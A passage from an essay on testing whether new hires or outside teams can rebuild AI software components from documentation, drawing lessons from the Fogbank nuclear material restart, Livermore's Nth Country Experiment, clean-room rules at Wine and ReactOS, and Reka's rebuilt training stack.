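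*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing changes by newcomers. The experiment had 151 participants, nearly all professional developers. Some added a feature to a web application, with or without an AI assistant. New participants then developed a randomly assigned solution further without AI. Neither their speed nor their code quality differed significantly according to whether the earlier developer had used AI. That is mildly reassuring about AI-written code, although the experiment took place in late 2024, before coding agents were common. But everyone in the later phase was new to the code they received, so the experiment did not compare newcomers with the code's original authors. The quality score also penalised patterns that make code hard to read, so a tidy patch that ignored an existing facility could still score well.

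Some research on documentation avoids the problem. *Restructure This (2026)* compares a restructured contributor guide for the open-source Transformers library with the original, using tasks that newcomers can do without deep knowledge of the system, such as translating a line of documentation into Tibetan. These tasks make sense for a project that wants to welcome volunteers, but they don't test whether those volunteers could take over the design.

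None of these experiments tested whether newcomers' changes fitted the design they inherited. Naur's weaker claim remains plausible and nearly untested, so a company should design its test of recent hires to check whether the claim holds for its own documents.

### Testing recent hires

If newcomers can freely consult the authors, a good result may show only that the authors were available. Anyone who had inspected group B's finished compiler would have concluded that the documentation was adequate. Organisers should either withhold advice or allow questions only in writing and keep a log. The log would help them distinguish gaps in the documents from cases where the newcomer didn't recognise an answer that was already there. Organisers should also save the team's design proposals from before it received any advice, because group B's early proposals revealed the problem. A short log doesn't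 prove that the documents are good. Four of the five developers at Beko said they hesitated to ask questions because they didn't want to interrupt colleagues.

A working build is not enough for a pass either. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026) gave ten experienced developers an AI coding agent and an unfamiliar application of about 67,000 lines. One participant's work passed 112 of 136 automated tests, but the participant scored zero for understanding and said, "No understanding; I didn't really look at any files." Another passed only 31 tests but scored 10 out of 14 for understanding. Among the students Balepur and colleagues tested, performance on the initial task also barely predicted how well they understood their code. A ban on AI removes the easiest way to get working code without understanding it, but group B presumably wrote its proposals without AI, and patches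 of that kind can work well.

Once the replacement works, the organisers should ask for a change the team did not expect. With a checkpoint loader, they might ask the team to resume a training run on fewer chips than it started with. Suppose the existing saving code already records how it divided the weights among the chips. A team that understands the design will use those records to divide them again, but one that doesn't may write a special routine that handles only the requested number of chips. Both solutions would pass a test of that one case, so the original authors would have to judge which fits the design. Judging this is more work than timing the change, the kind of measurement METR used to compare maintainers with contractors.

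Authors may favor solutions that match their own habits. To limit this, they should write down in advance which facilities a good solution would use, then judge the solutions, including one by an author, without knowing who wrote each. They also need to understand the design. If they only directed agents and approved the results, they may be no better able to judge than the newcomers, which is a good reason to test the authors first.

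The organisers must also decide whether they want a faithful reconstruction or a fresh solution, because the two need different pass criteria.

| | Faithful reconstruction | Fresh solution |
|---|---|---|
| Task for the loader | Replace the missing loader within the existing design | Write new saving and loading code in any format |
| Existing checkpoints | The new loader must read them | It need not read them |
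| The unexpected change must fit | The original design | The team's own design |
| What a pass shows | The documents conveyed enough of the design to work within it | The company's staff can replace the component |

Naur would expect the fresh solution to be the better engineering choice once the authors have gone. But a team could write one while barely opening the company's documents, so doing so is a poor test of whether those documents are good enough. If the organisers ask for a reconstruction and the newcomers build something different that works, the newcomers have failed the documentation test. The organisers should record separately that the newcomers could replace the component.

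## Successors inside the same institution: the Fogbank material

Naur's group B could ask the original authors for help whenever it got stuck. In the 2000s, the US nuclear weapons complex had to resume making a material code-named Fogbank for the W76, a submarine-launched warhead. It had few records and almost nobody left to ask. Fogbank's composition and purpose are secret, but government auditors have published a good deal about what went wrong.

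### Eight years from plan to warhead

*Nuclear Weapons* (2009) is an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress. It describes how the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains US warheads, began a programme in 2000 to extend the life of the W76 warhead. The programme needed Fogbank, a material that NNSA's plants had last made in quantity in the 1980s. The plants had kept few records of the process, and almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left. The production facilities had closed in the 1990s, and only a small pilot plant was still standing.

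NNSA ranked Fogbank among the programme's highest risks from the outset. It planned to open a new plant by March 2005, which would leave two years to relearn the process before full production. Meanwhile, engineers would practise at the pilot plant, and NNSA would look into a substitute that was easier to make.

The new plant opened about a year late. NNSA ran the pilot plant from 2000 to 2003, moved the money to other warheads, then paid for some more work in 2004. It dropped the substitute almost at once because it could not yet show with computer models that a substitute would behave the same way, and because the Navy preferred a material with a record in nuclear tests. NNSA was also confident that it could make Fogbank because it had done so before. But the staff who drew lessons from another warhead's refurbishment had already warned against assuming that "we did it before so we can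 do it again".

In March 2007, NNSA found problems in the final batches from the new plant. It declared a "Code Blue", which made Fogbank a priority at the design laboratories and factories, but still missed its September deadline.

| Step | Planned date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| New plant opens | March 2005 | Opened about a year late |
| First refurbished W76 | September 2007 | Completed in September 2008 |
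| Navy starts replacing old warheads | April 2008 | Navy still had no new ones in May 2009 |

GAO puts the extra cost at $69 million. NNSA spent $22 million on fixing production and $23 million on developing a substitute after all. The other $24 million went to keeping the warhead assembly plant on standby for a year, including keeping its technicians in practice. Some accounts give $92 million because they count the $23 million twice.

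### An ingredient nobody knew they needed

Los Alamos, one of the design laboratories, explained the technical cause in "Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained", a 2009 article in its *Nuclear Weapons Journal*. The original feed material contained an impurity, and the old purification method left some of it in. This residue subtly changed the structure of the product, and a later manufacturing step depended on that change. Nobody had documented the dependence, tested for it or controlled it.

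The new plant made a worse product because it purified its feed more thoroughly, which removed too much of an impurity that the process needed. *Chasing Fogbank* (Desmond, 2016), a column for software developers, says the modern cleaning processes did not exist when the plants first made the material. Once investigators understood the impurity's role, the team worked out how much of it the process required. The plant now adds that amount in a separate step and monitors it.

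GAO had described lost knowledge, but nobody had ever known that the impurity mattered. Even if NNSA had kept every record and every employee, nobody could have told the new team to leave the impurity in. Naur doubted that authors could put their whole theory of a program into documents, but Fogbank's original makers had an incomplete theory to begin with.

The original makers would therefore probably have passed a comprehension audit. They could have described every step and given a reason for it, and they had a working product to show. Their one clue was that they had noted production failures similar to those the new team later met. An auditor could have asked them for a list of failures they had never explained. Auditors need not fail a team over an open question, as with the fictional engineer's unexplained benchmark score, but they should record it, since the answer may matter when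 the company changes its equipment.

A rebuild test might not have helped either. If the original makers had used their usual supplies, the impurity would have come with the feed and the batch would have turned out well. They would have failed only with the cleaner feed, and that failure would have been very informative because nobody could have attributed it to forgetting.

### Unnoticed dependencies in an AI stack

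AI software can have many dependencies like this. Computers round numbers, so adding up a long list in a different order can give a slightly different total, and a new generation of chips may change the order. A training recipe might be stable partly because of rounding behaviour that nobody chose. Default settings in libraries also create dependencies. Many optimisers add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero, and popular libraries use different values for it. An engineer who has never thought about the constant still relies on the library's default.

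A closer match to Fogbank could occur in training data. Suppose an old program that extracts text from web pages leaves in scraps of formatting, and models learn from these scraps how tables work. A team rebuilds the program, and the new version removes the scraps. It beats the old one on every measure of clean text, but the next model is worse at reading tables.

A checkpoint loader could have the same kind of hidden weakness. Suppose the saving code splits a model into numbered files, and the loader gives them to the chips in the order the storage system lists them. The current system lists files in the order they arrived, which happens to be correct. Its replacement lists them alphabetically, which puts file 10 before file 2. If all the files are the same size, training may resume without crashing but with weights on the wrong chips. The two orders agree for up to nine files, so a small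 trial would miss the fault. The loader's authors could rebuild it from memory, repeat their assumption about file order and pass the test.

The debugging flag behind Anthropic's crashing training jobs was probably a real dependency of this sort. Crashes are easy to notice, but the Fogbank plant ran and produced poor material. The equivalent for an AI company would be a model slightly worse than it should be, with no error message to help engineers find the cause.

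Organisers can look for such dependencies by running the replacement under new conditions, such as a different generation of chips, newer libraries, another storage system or freshly processed data. They should run the original component under the same conditions. If both versions fail, the stack probably depends on something that nobody had noticed, and the team is not at fault. If only the replacement fails, the team has missed something that the original handles.

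This method finds only the dependencies that somebody thinks to disturb. Small trials can also miss problems. NNSA learned at the pilot plant that certain techniques strongly affected quality, but the full-scale plant still produced bad batches in 2007. NNSA did less pilot work than it had planned, and doing more might have exposed the problem. A small training run could likewise miss a fault that appears only across thousands of chips.

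Software has an advantage over chemistry here because a company can save an exact copy of its code, libraries and settings and run it again without understanding why it works. NNSA might have avoided much of its trouble by repeating the old purification step exactly. But a saved copy stops being useful when the company can no longer get the chips it runs on, or when somebody needs to change it. Desmond similarly argues that documentation written to help people revive an old project can fill important gaps, but that even a large investment in it will not catch everything. He illustrates this with Fogbank and gives no data from software projects.

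### How much of the delay came from lost knowledge

GAO mostly blamed management. The new plant was the first that the Y-12 site in Tennessee had built in 30 years, and its schedule left no room for delays. The contractor underestimated how long it would take to train staff and calibrate instruments. NNSA and the contractor disagreed about safety rules, and NNSA insisted on stricter ones at a late stage. The manager of the W76 programme could not settle the dispute because the people building the plant reported to a different office. GAO observed that the plant's one-year delay almost exactly matched the delay of the whole programme.

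The dates support GAO's reading. The plant opened around March 2006 and, according to NNSA, had been making Fogbank successfully since spring 2008. Relearning the process therefore took about two years, as NNSA had predicted. If the plant had opened on time, the first warhead might have been ready on schedule. But the emergency effort may have sped up the relearning, so the match with the prediction could be partly luck.

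NNSA also had trouble with work that involved no forgotten process. It tried to develop a new material for the B61 bomb, failed to manufacture it, and eventually went back to reusing the old material. The refurbishment of the W87 warhead ran about two years late and more than $300 million over budget, and GAO traced many of its problems to inadequate management and unclear leadership. Given this record, NNSA might well have been late with Fogbank even if all the old staff had stayed.

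NNSA denied having lost the knowledge. In an FAQ reprinted in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), it blamed the ordinary difficulties of starting a complex production process from scratch, but conceded that the departure of experienced staff "further complicated the task". The denial may be right in a narrow sense, since NNSA could have had the whole written recipe and still found no mention of the impurity's role.

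Several parties had an interest in how people understood the episode. NNSA had its reputation to protect. Advocates of a new warhead design had used the Fogbank crisis to argue that the country could not keep refurbishing old warheads indefinitely. Nuclear Watch New Mexico, which favours disarmament, drew the opposite conclusion. Its *Curating the Stockpile* treats the Los Alamos article as proof that restarting production had merely needed "some emphasis". That is too dismissive, because the 2007 deadline was missed even after Fogbank was given priority, and somebody still had to discover what the impurity did.

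Lost knowledge therefore explains at most part of the $69 million. Only $22 million went on fixing production, and any new plant would probably have needed some of that. But NNSA had identified the loss as a risk in 2000, so it was not an excuse invented afterwards. The agency set aside two years to relearn something its own plants had once done routinely. An AI company could not wait that long to restore its serving stack.

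Management can distort the result of a rebuild test too. If a team spends three days waiting for chips, or for permission to open a log, its late finish is weak evidence of what its members know. Organisers should record waiting time separately from working time and note who could have ended each delay.

Developing a substitute cost about as much as fixing Fogbank, though neither figure includes the new plant. This modestly supports Naur's advice to start again rather than reconstruct the original. NNSA kept using Fogbank because both it and the Navy wanted all W76 warheads to have the same material. A company might have a similar reason to restore an old component exactly, especially if many other programs depend on its quirks.

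### Why a few experts are not enough

The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi had warned of this kind of loss before NNSA tried to restart production. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), they argued that designing a bomb depends heavily on tacit knowledge. They also argued that if the designers stopped work and trained no successors, nuclear weapons would in an important but qualified sense have been "uninvented", and later designers would partly have to reinvent them. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes their definition of tacit knowledge as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". The role of the impurity doesn't fit even this broad definition, because nobody knew it in any form. Knowing how to run the old plant well is a better example of tacit knowledge.

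*Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, by Mackenzie and Spinardi, takes some of its evidence from countries that tried to copy the first American bomb. It reports that a spy gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description in 1945. Soviet physicists were among the best in Europe and Stalin gave the work top priority, but they still needed four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken. Much of that time went on producing plutonium in a country that the war had devastated, so the delay was not due only to missing tacit knowledge.

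Britain is a better guide to choosing a team, because several British scientists had worked on the American bomb. Britain too set out to copy it, but took longer than the original project and ended up with a significantly different design. The returning scientists were able original authors, but they had been a small part of a very large group. Los Alamos had needed several thousand staff, many of them for engineering tasks that the physicists had underestimated. Before the laboratory opened, the physicist Eugene Wigner had advised a colleague not to join because the work would be too easy. Britain also had to produce its own plutonium, so again the absence of former colleagues explains only part of the delay.

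MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed American weapons designers, who relied on computer programs of up to a million lines. The designers insisted that these programs did not remove the need for human judgement. The United States had at most a few dozen fully experienced designers, and the number was falling fast.

That makes the knowledge sound like the property of a small elite, which does not fit Fogbank well. In 2000, NNSA still had its design laboratories but was short of people who had made the material in a factory. In a 2007 reply to MacKenzie and Spinardi, the sociologist Benjamin Sims argued that knowledge of nuclear weapons is spread over many specialties, and that the specialists must also know how to work together. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) similarly treats a weapons complex as a network of materials, skills and institutions, and the erosion of tacit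 knowledge as only one of the ways it can break down.

The impurity problem supports Sims. A purification expert would have seen cleaner feed as an improvement, while an expert in the later manufacturing step would have seen bad material arriving and might not have known that the cleaning process had changed. To find the cause, somebody had to connect the change in cleaning to the bad material. NNSA says it drew on people from across the weapons complex and from private industry to solve its production problems.

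A working group with all the needed roles is a better choice for a rebuild test than three or four of the company's best engineers. The best engineers may well succeed, but the company would learn little about what its ordinary staff could do in an emergency. Their failure would also be hard to interpret, since it might only mean that nobody on the team knew the storage system. For the checkpoint loader, the working group would include an engineer who knows the storage system, someone who understands the optimiser, an operator who has restarted real training runs, and a researcher who can tell whether a resumed run is healthy.

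Organisers can identify the people in these roles better by listing everyone whose help was needed to fix the last year's serious failures than by consulting the company's organisation chart. The list may include an operator who has kept a component running but whom nobody regards as its author. Sometimes it will show only an AI agent. The organisers would then need to ask which employee would do that job without the agent. If nobody can say, they have found a gap before the test begins.

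When several people could fill a role, the organisers should choose among them at random, so that the company cannot always pick its strongest performer. They must also decide whether the members should already know one another. An existing team shows how well people work together now, while a group drawn from different teams shows whether the company could assemble a replacement after resignations. The mixed group may do worse simply because its members have to learn whom to ask about what, but the company would face that difficulty in a real emergency too.

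A comprehension audit covers only part of this, because a team could pass even if its members had never combined what they know. In a rebuild, the storage engineer has to tell the optimiser specialist that the files may arrive in a different order, and the specialist has to understand why that matters.

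## Outsiders with only public sources: the Nth Country Experiment

NNSA's engineers worked for the institution that had once made Fogbank, and they could read whatever records it had kept. In the 1960s, by contrast, the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory at Livermore, California, which designed American nuclear weapons, asked a few young physicists to design a bomb with no inside information. Four countries had the bomb at the time. Analysts called the question of which country would get it next the "Nth country problem", so the laboratory named its project the Nth Country Experiment. Censors have removed most of the physics from the published reports but left a good deal about how the laboratory ran the test.

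### Three physicists, part time

The Nth Country Experiment tested whether "a few capable physicists, unfamiliar with nuclear weapons" could produce a credible weapon design from unclassified technology (Frank, 1967, *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment*). Frank, a Livermore weapons designer, helped to run the experiment and edited the report. A country that wanted the bomb would also have to produce nuclear material, but the experiment dealt only with the design.

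The laboratory began the experiment in May 1964 with David Dobson and David Pipkorn, postdoctoral researchers who agreed to work half time for a year. Robert Selden, an Army officer assigned to Livermore, joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn later left the project. All three had received their PhDs in 1964 for work that had little to do with weapons. Selden's thesis was about liquid helium. According to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026), the laboratory chose them for their ignorance of the subject. Selden did not know this at his interview. He tried to recall all the nuclear physics he could and found it odd that the interviewer didn't mind how little he could recall.

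They were well above average as physicists, though. The National Security Archive (2025), which publishes declassified documents, reports that Frank, when asked, did not think just any three physicists could have done the job. These three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs, and the laboratory looked for postdocs who had shown they could do independent research.

The experiment lasted almost three years but used only three man-years of work. *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969) reports that almost half of that work went into the final report and other documentation. The designers had earlier estimated half a man-year for the report alone, and they said that writing it had clarified their ideas. A company that wants a record others can check should plan for documentation to take a similar share of the work.

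### Questions in writing only

The designers could use any unclassified source they found, as long as they could identify it afterwards. Livermore staff would do calculations and other support work for them, as a real government's staff would. But this meant the people answering the team's questions already knew how to design a bomb.

The rules required the designers to put every technical request in writing, state exactly what result they wanted and send it through a single contact, A. J. Hudgins. A committee arranged the work and replied in writing. Dobson and colleagues explain that the laboratory wanted to prevent leaks, even through "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions". The support staff could use only techniques from the open literature. They gave the designers the results of calculations but not the computer programs.

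The committee also never volunteered information. Frank compared it to a New Englander who, when a tourist asks whether this road goes to Boston, says yes without mentioning that the tourist is driving the wrong way. The designers thought that finding the right questions was a major part of the problem, so a more helpful committee would have done part of the test for the participants. An AI company's staff would need the same restraint. If an outside team asks how fast its checkpoint loader runs on 64 chips, the staff should report the time and not mention a fault that will appear only on 1,000.

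### A log of every possible leak

US law classifies most information about nuclear weapon design, whoever produces it. The designers therefore needed security clearances and had to work inside the laboratory, among the people whose knowledge they had to avoid. Before the laboratory evaluated their final design, Dobson and Selden wrote down everything that might have given them an unfair advantage.

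The experimenters first recorded what they had known at the start. Dobson's wife had been a chemistry technician at Livermore. One of Selden's professors had spent part of a lecture reminiscing about Los Alamos, and the Army had given Selden three hours of instruction on the effects of nuclear weapons. Dobson had once seen a model of a chain reaction made of mousetraps and ping-pong balls. They then listed by number the buildings each of them had entered, and Dobson gave reasons for his visits, such as getting apparatus repaired at the glass shop. They also recorded visits to open days and a family lecture on the laboratory's weapons, where the speaker said he would try not to help any Nth country in the audience.

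Stray hints were harder to control. One colleague told Dobson that he would now learn how nuclear explosives work and started to describe something surprising about them, but Dobson cut him off and left. Another time, a secretary rushed to collect seminar notices that had gone out before anyone declassified them, and the team inferred from the commotion that the topic mattered. The designers also speculated about a paperweight on a colleague's desk but never asked what it was.

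In July 1966, Selden heard a man in the next office drawing on a blackboard, caught one suggestive word and decided to leave. Later that day he explained the experiment to the man and asked to be warned in future. The man agreed, and said that listening to the discussion would probably have disqualified Selden.

Dobson pointed out that none of these remarks would have counted as a leak if they had come from someone who knew nothing about weapons. Similarly, at an AI company, hearing "We don't bother with that" from an engineer who maintains the training stack, rather than from a stranger, might save a team a week.

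Somebody also asked the designers where they had found a technical term and symbol. Organisers of a rebuild test could easily copy this check, since a team's notes may contain a company's internal name for something even if nobody on the team remembers hearing it.

The log has weaknesses. The designers compiled it late and partly from memory, and Selden supplied Pipkorn's entries second-hand. The designers also couldn't record hints they had absorbed without noticing. An AI team should log each incident the day it happens, with the exact words and the speaker's name.

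### Keeping an outside AI team clean

An AI company can avoid Livermore's biggest problem by having the outside team work somewhere else. The team can also rent chips and run its own experiments, so it will need much less help from people who know the answer.

Former employees of the company can't join the team, but it is less clear whether former employees of rival labs should. They have not seen this company's code, but they may know unpublished methods that several labs use. If the company wants to learn what people can work out from public sources alone, it should exclude them too. If it wants to know whether it could hire replacements in an emergency, it should include them, because they are the people it would hire, and mention their background in the published result.

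Wine, a volunteer project that makes free software for running Windows programs on other operating systems, bars anyone who has seen the Windows source code from contributing. Julliard (2007), in *Legal issues for contribution code into Wine*, told an enquirer that having seen even part of it was enough to bar someone, because the project could not take any risk. The only exception is that people who have seen the code for a few add-on components may work on the rest of Wine if they say so publicly.

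ReactOS, a free operating system designed to be compatible with Windows, chose a milder rule. In January 2006, the project suspended public access to its code repository after allegations of copyright and trade secret violations, according to *ReactOS Project Status* (Edwards, 2006). The project knew of four developers who had seen leaked Windows code. Each privately told the project which sections they had seen, and it barred them from working on the matching modules. It also planned to audit all its code, which it warned could take years, and to make major contributors sign a policy.

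Both projects were mainly worried about the law. A source in *ReactOS suspends development for source code review* said that developers are in a grey area when they reuse know-how gained from somebody else's code without copying the code. In a rebuild test, such reuse is clearly contamination, because the test measures know-how.

Leaks from AI companies make the choice of rule important. In March, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had accidentally released about 500,000 lines of code for Claude Code, its coding agent. *Claude Code's source code appears to have leaked* (VentureBeat, 2026) reported that thousands of developers were analysing it within hours. A rule as strict as Wine's would now exclude many capable engineers for little benefit, because the leaked code mostly concerned how the agent uses tools, not how the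 company trains or serves its models. The ReactOS rule seems better here. Someone who has read leaked code for one component can help rebuild an unrelated one if they declare what they saw.

Leaked material can also reach people second-hand. The Engineer's Codex article *Diving into Claude Code's Source Code Leak* describes a developer who copied the leaked code, used an AI tool to rewrite it in another programming language and published the result. More than 75,000 people bookmarked that version on the code-sharing site GitHub. An engineer could study it without opening the original. "Public sources" should therefore mean material that its owner chose to publish, and should exclude anything derived from a leak. Organisers can give the team a list of known leaks and derived versions to avoid. They should also block AI summaries in search engines, which might repeat leaked details and would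 break the ban on AI help.

| Entry in the contamination log | Response |
|---|---|
| A member once worked for the company | Exclude the member |
| A member has read leaked code for this component | Exclude the member from this rebuild |
| A member has read leaked code for an unrelated product | Record it and let the member take part |
| A friend at the company makes a chance remark about the component | Record it and ask the friend to avoid the subject |
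| A member receives a substantial hint | Pause the affected work until independent judges rule on it |

The judges should rule on each entry before they know whether the team succeeded. Otherwise a company that dislikes the result can blame it on one of the entries, such as a lunch.

The team should not receive inside information even after it submits its work. Dobson and Selden spent months briefing officials, who had to word their questions without revealing anything classified. The laboratory's staff did not talk openly with the two men until September 1968, so before then the laboratory could put new questions to people who knew only what they had worked out from public sources.

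### What the design distorted

The rules required the designers to assume that any material could be made into any shape. This kept them focused on the design but removed much of the work of a real weapons programme. According to an appendix to Frank's report, a small weapons factory would need an estimated 400 staff, not counting those who produced the plutonium.

The written exchanges left a complete record but took a lot of time, as the designers struggled to word their requests and interpret the replies. At first they postponed some questions and never asked others, because they didn't want to look foolish to the senior colleagues who would read them. Later, they skipped a request to save time and then spent longer checking their own estimates. Frank thought the team missed the "vital feedback process" of defending its work to equally talented people with different skills. The same team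 might well have done better under normal conditions. An outside AI team should be free to argue with other engineers who have passed the same contamination checks, and should have to write only when it wants something from insiders.

The designers also chose the harder of two approaches, partly because they found it "more sophisticated, challenging and hence appealing". They said they could have submitted the easier design much sooner. F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, two Livermore physicists who reviewed the work, remarked that a real government might care more about quick results. Engineers in a rebuild test could be similarly tempted, for example to write an elegant loader that can spread a model over any number of chips when the company needs one that works on its present cluster by Friday. The organisers should give the team a deadline and tell it what matters most.

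The designers also underestimated how long they needed. Towards the end of 1965, they thought they could submit a final design in "a month or two". They submitted it in December 1966, and later said they would have handed in the earlier version if they had known how long the rest would take. If the laboratory had stopped the experiment after one year, as it originally planned, the team would not have had even a first complete design. A rebuild test with a fixed deadline could similarly fail a team that only needed more time. Organisers can save a copy of the work at the deadline, grade it, and let the team carry on.

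Knowing that a bomb could work gave the designers a large advantage over the scientists of the wartime bomb project. Burr (2003), in *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns*, quotes General Leslie Groves, who had directed that project, as saying that the big secret was "that the thing went off". The designers could also draw on two decades of published research. Knowing that a system can be built does not distort a rebuild test, because a company that lost its serving stack would still know that such software can exist. But a successful rebuild is not evidence that the team could have invented the original.

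### The dispute over whether it would have worked

Burr called the experiment a success, based on journalists' interviews with the participants. Dobson recalled that after the last briefing, Frank told him and Selden that their bomb "would have made a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima.

The historian Alex Wellerstein pointed out in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)* (2012) that nothing in the censored summary report implied that anyone except the designers expected the bomb to work as planned. Eby and Germain, who had access to better computer programs, got results that disagreed with two of the designers' numbers, and wrote that "confidence in the expected yield is unwarranted". Wellerstein found Frank's comparison with Hiroshima too vague to settle anything. His hunch was that the explosion would have been no more than a few kilotons,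 if there was one at all, because three new PhDs would not have had enough of the necessary skills. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019) also treats the outcome as undetermined.

Documents that the National Security Archive published in 2025 make it more likely that the experiment succeeded. In his introduction to the 1968 briefings, Frank said that it had succeeded and that this fact was unclassified. A State Department notice from the time called the result "a workable nuclear weapons design". When the experiment ended in April 1967, the committee threw the designers a party, with a cake inscribed "Welcome to the Club". Livermore's own experts therefore seem to have believed in the design, which answers one of Wellerstein's main objections. But Frank had helped run the experiment, the official who wrote the notice had learned of it from a briefing,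 and the calculations are still secret.

Eby and Germain's criticism may not contradict this. In the passages that survive, they doubted the predicted size of the explosion, but an explosion could differ from the prediction and still be devastating. The goal was also vague, since nobody told the designers how large a "militarily significant" explosion had to be. An AI company can avoid such disputes by setting numerical criteria in advance. For the checkpoint loader, it might require that for 1,000 training steps, the model's prediction error stay within a stated margin of the error in an uninterrupted run.

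### A design on paper and a working rebuild

Nobody built the bomb, and the laboratory "tested" it only hypothetically, so even the favourable evidence concerns a credible design rather than a working product. It suggests that three carefully chosen physicists, with access to Livermore's computers, once produced a design that the laboratory's experts thought would work. One success shows that this is possible, but not how often similar teams would manage it. Nautilus therefore goes too far in concluding that a country needs little more than a good library, some electronics and a metal workshop to design such a weapon.

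The designers considered their design credible without a test, but they saw no way to produce a credible untested design for a thermonuclear weapon, which is more complex.

Software engineers have less excuse for stopping at a paper design, because they can run what they write. Suppose an outside team writes in its design document that its checkpoint loader will restore the weights, the optimiser and the run's position in the training data. Training programs often fetch data a little before the model needs it. If the saved position includes data that was fetched but not yet used, the resumed run will skip that data. Reviewers could easily miss this error when reading the document, but they could find it by comparing the data used in an interrupted run with the data used in an uninterrupted one.

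Scale is the expensive part of a software rebuild. Few companies would lend outsiders thousands of chips, so the team will probably have to demonstrate its work on a few dozen. Such a rebuild is much better evidence than a document, but it can't yet replace the company's stack. The published result should include the number of chips the team used or, for serving software, the number of simultaneous users the software handled.

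### When the outsiders' results become secret

The designers used only public sources, but the law made their conclusions secret as soon as they reached them. According to Dobson and colleagues, the laboratory could disclose that the experiment had taken place and succeeded, but almost every other detail was secret. Decades later, the Energy Department still withheld the whole bibliography, although every item on it was unclassified. Secrecy News' *Nuclear Secrecy* (2021) says that the US government last classified privately generated information about nuclear weapons in 2001, and calls the policy that allows this "constitutionally questionable".

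Withholding the designers' list of public documents makes sense because they had worked through a large literature and found out which parts of it helped. The next team could save months by starting from that list. An outside AI team's reading list and notes on dead ends might likewise be more useful to a competitor than the finished component.

Ordinary AI software doesn't become secret automatically in this way. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes the most advanced AI models as hard to control through conventional legal mechanisms such as export controls. Secrecy for an outside rebuild would probably depend mostly on a contract. The team may reasonably feel entitled to publish or sell work based on public sources, so the two sides should settle this before the work starts. The contract should also require the company to publish whether the team passed, because a company that can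 decide afterwards may hide a failure, or a success that shows how easily others could copy its software.

If the company announced only that the team succeeded, outsiders would argue about the result, as they still do about Livermore's. The company should also publish the task, the access level, the members' relevant experience, the hours they worked, the pass criteria and a summary of the contamination log. It can show the code and the reading list to independent reviewers, who would publish their own verdict. Livermore's evaluators worked for the laboratory that ran the experiment, so their approval is less convincing than outside reviewers' approval would be. For a component such as a checkpoint loader, which open-source software already provides, the company could probably publish everything.

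## AI stacks rebuilt outside the company that built them: Reka and SGLang

Two groups of AI engineers have rebuilt large systems and run them, whereas nobody built the bomb that Livermore's physicists designed. In 2023 and 2024, researchers from Google and elsewhere built a new training and serving stack at the startup Reka. In 2025, the engineers behind SGLang, an open-source program for serving language models, reproduced the serving system of the Chinese AI lab DeepSeek. Neither group was taking a test, so nobody controlled what they could consult.

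### What Reka's researchers remembered

Yi Tay helped lead work on Google's PaLM 2 language model before he co-founded Reka in spring 2023. His March 2024 blog post, *Training great LLMs entirely from ground up in the wilderness*, describes starting again without Google's tools.

Reka's team falls between the usual categories. The former Google staff were original authors, but they had built a different stack and weren't trying to copy it. Others had just finished their PhDs. A strict test of whether public sources are enough to rebuild a stack would exclude the former lab employees, because they could also draw on what they learned inside the lab.

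Their most valuable contribution was judgement about training recipes. A large lab can test many variants on small models, then try the best ones at larger and larger sizes. Reka couldn't afford that, so it ran very few small trials, changed many settings at once and relied on instinct. Tay thinks experience from earlier jobs narrowed the search and probably explains why so few attempts were enough.

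Part of that experience was knowing which published ideas to trust. *Reka Core, Flash, and Edge* (Ormazabal, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) lists the main components of Reka's architecture, all of which come from public papers. In the Latent Space podcast interview *The 10,000x Yolo Researcher Metagame*, Tay said he had run so many architecture experiments that he could choose easily. An outside team could read the same papers but would need many expensive runs to learn which of the hundreds of proposed improvements help.

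Reka's models were good for their time. Reka Flash came out in February 2024 and the larger Reka Core in April. Core scored 83.2% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 86.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4. At most five people worked on pretraining, the first phase, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Tay's *Returning to Google DeepMind* puts the whole technical team at fewer than 15.

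Tay's explanation is still a guess about his own success, and he says the risky runs "fortunately turned out well". No inexperienced team tried the same thing with the same budget, and no one can separate what Reka's engineers remembered from what they read.

### What Google had done for them

Tay had always trained large models on Google's TPU chips, using Google's systems for scheduling jobs and storing files. Reka mostly used Nvidia's GPUs. He found the basic software for programming and connecting them "the most alien thing to me ever", and spent his first few months struggling with everyday tools such as git.

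Reka chose PyTorch over T5X, the training code Tay knew best, which Google had published. T5X had little support outside Google and was falling out of use, and colleagues who had never worked there would have found it hard to learn. PyTorch was a popular framework that most of the team could use, although Tay could not.

He was also surprised that some outside codebases required him to write a converter before he could change how a model was divided among chips. At Google, the conversion had happened automatically. The checkpoint loader test for newcomers included this kind of change, because the run had to resume on fewer chips. A very experienced researcher could fail the test because he had used the feature for years but never had to build it.

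Tay didn't remember TPUs failing much either. Google's 20-billion-parameter UL2 model came from a job that someone had accidentally left running for a month, and the job never crashed. But he wasn't sure whether the chips were that reliable or whether a good hardware team had shielded him from failures. In a comprehension audit, he could have explained his model well and still known little about why the job had kept running.

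Organisers of a rebuild test therefore need to say which company services the team may use, such as job scheduling, storage and hardware support. If original authors succeed with all of these, the test shows that they know their component, but not that they could get it running on rented machines.

### Eight months of waiting, then broken servers

Tay left Google around the start of April 2023, but more than 90% of Reka's computing power arrived only in mid-December. Until then the company had about 500 of Nvidia's older A100 chips. At its peak it had roughly 2,500 A100s and 2,500 newer H100s across as many as six clusters. Flash appeared about two months after the December delivery, so most of the time from founding to first model reflects the wait for Nvidia's chips more than what the team knew.

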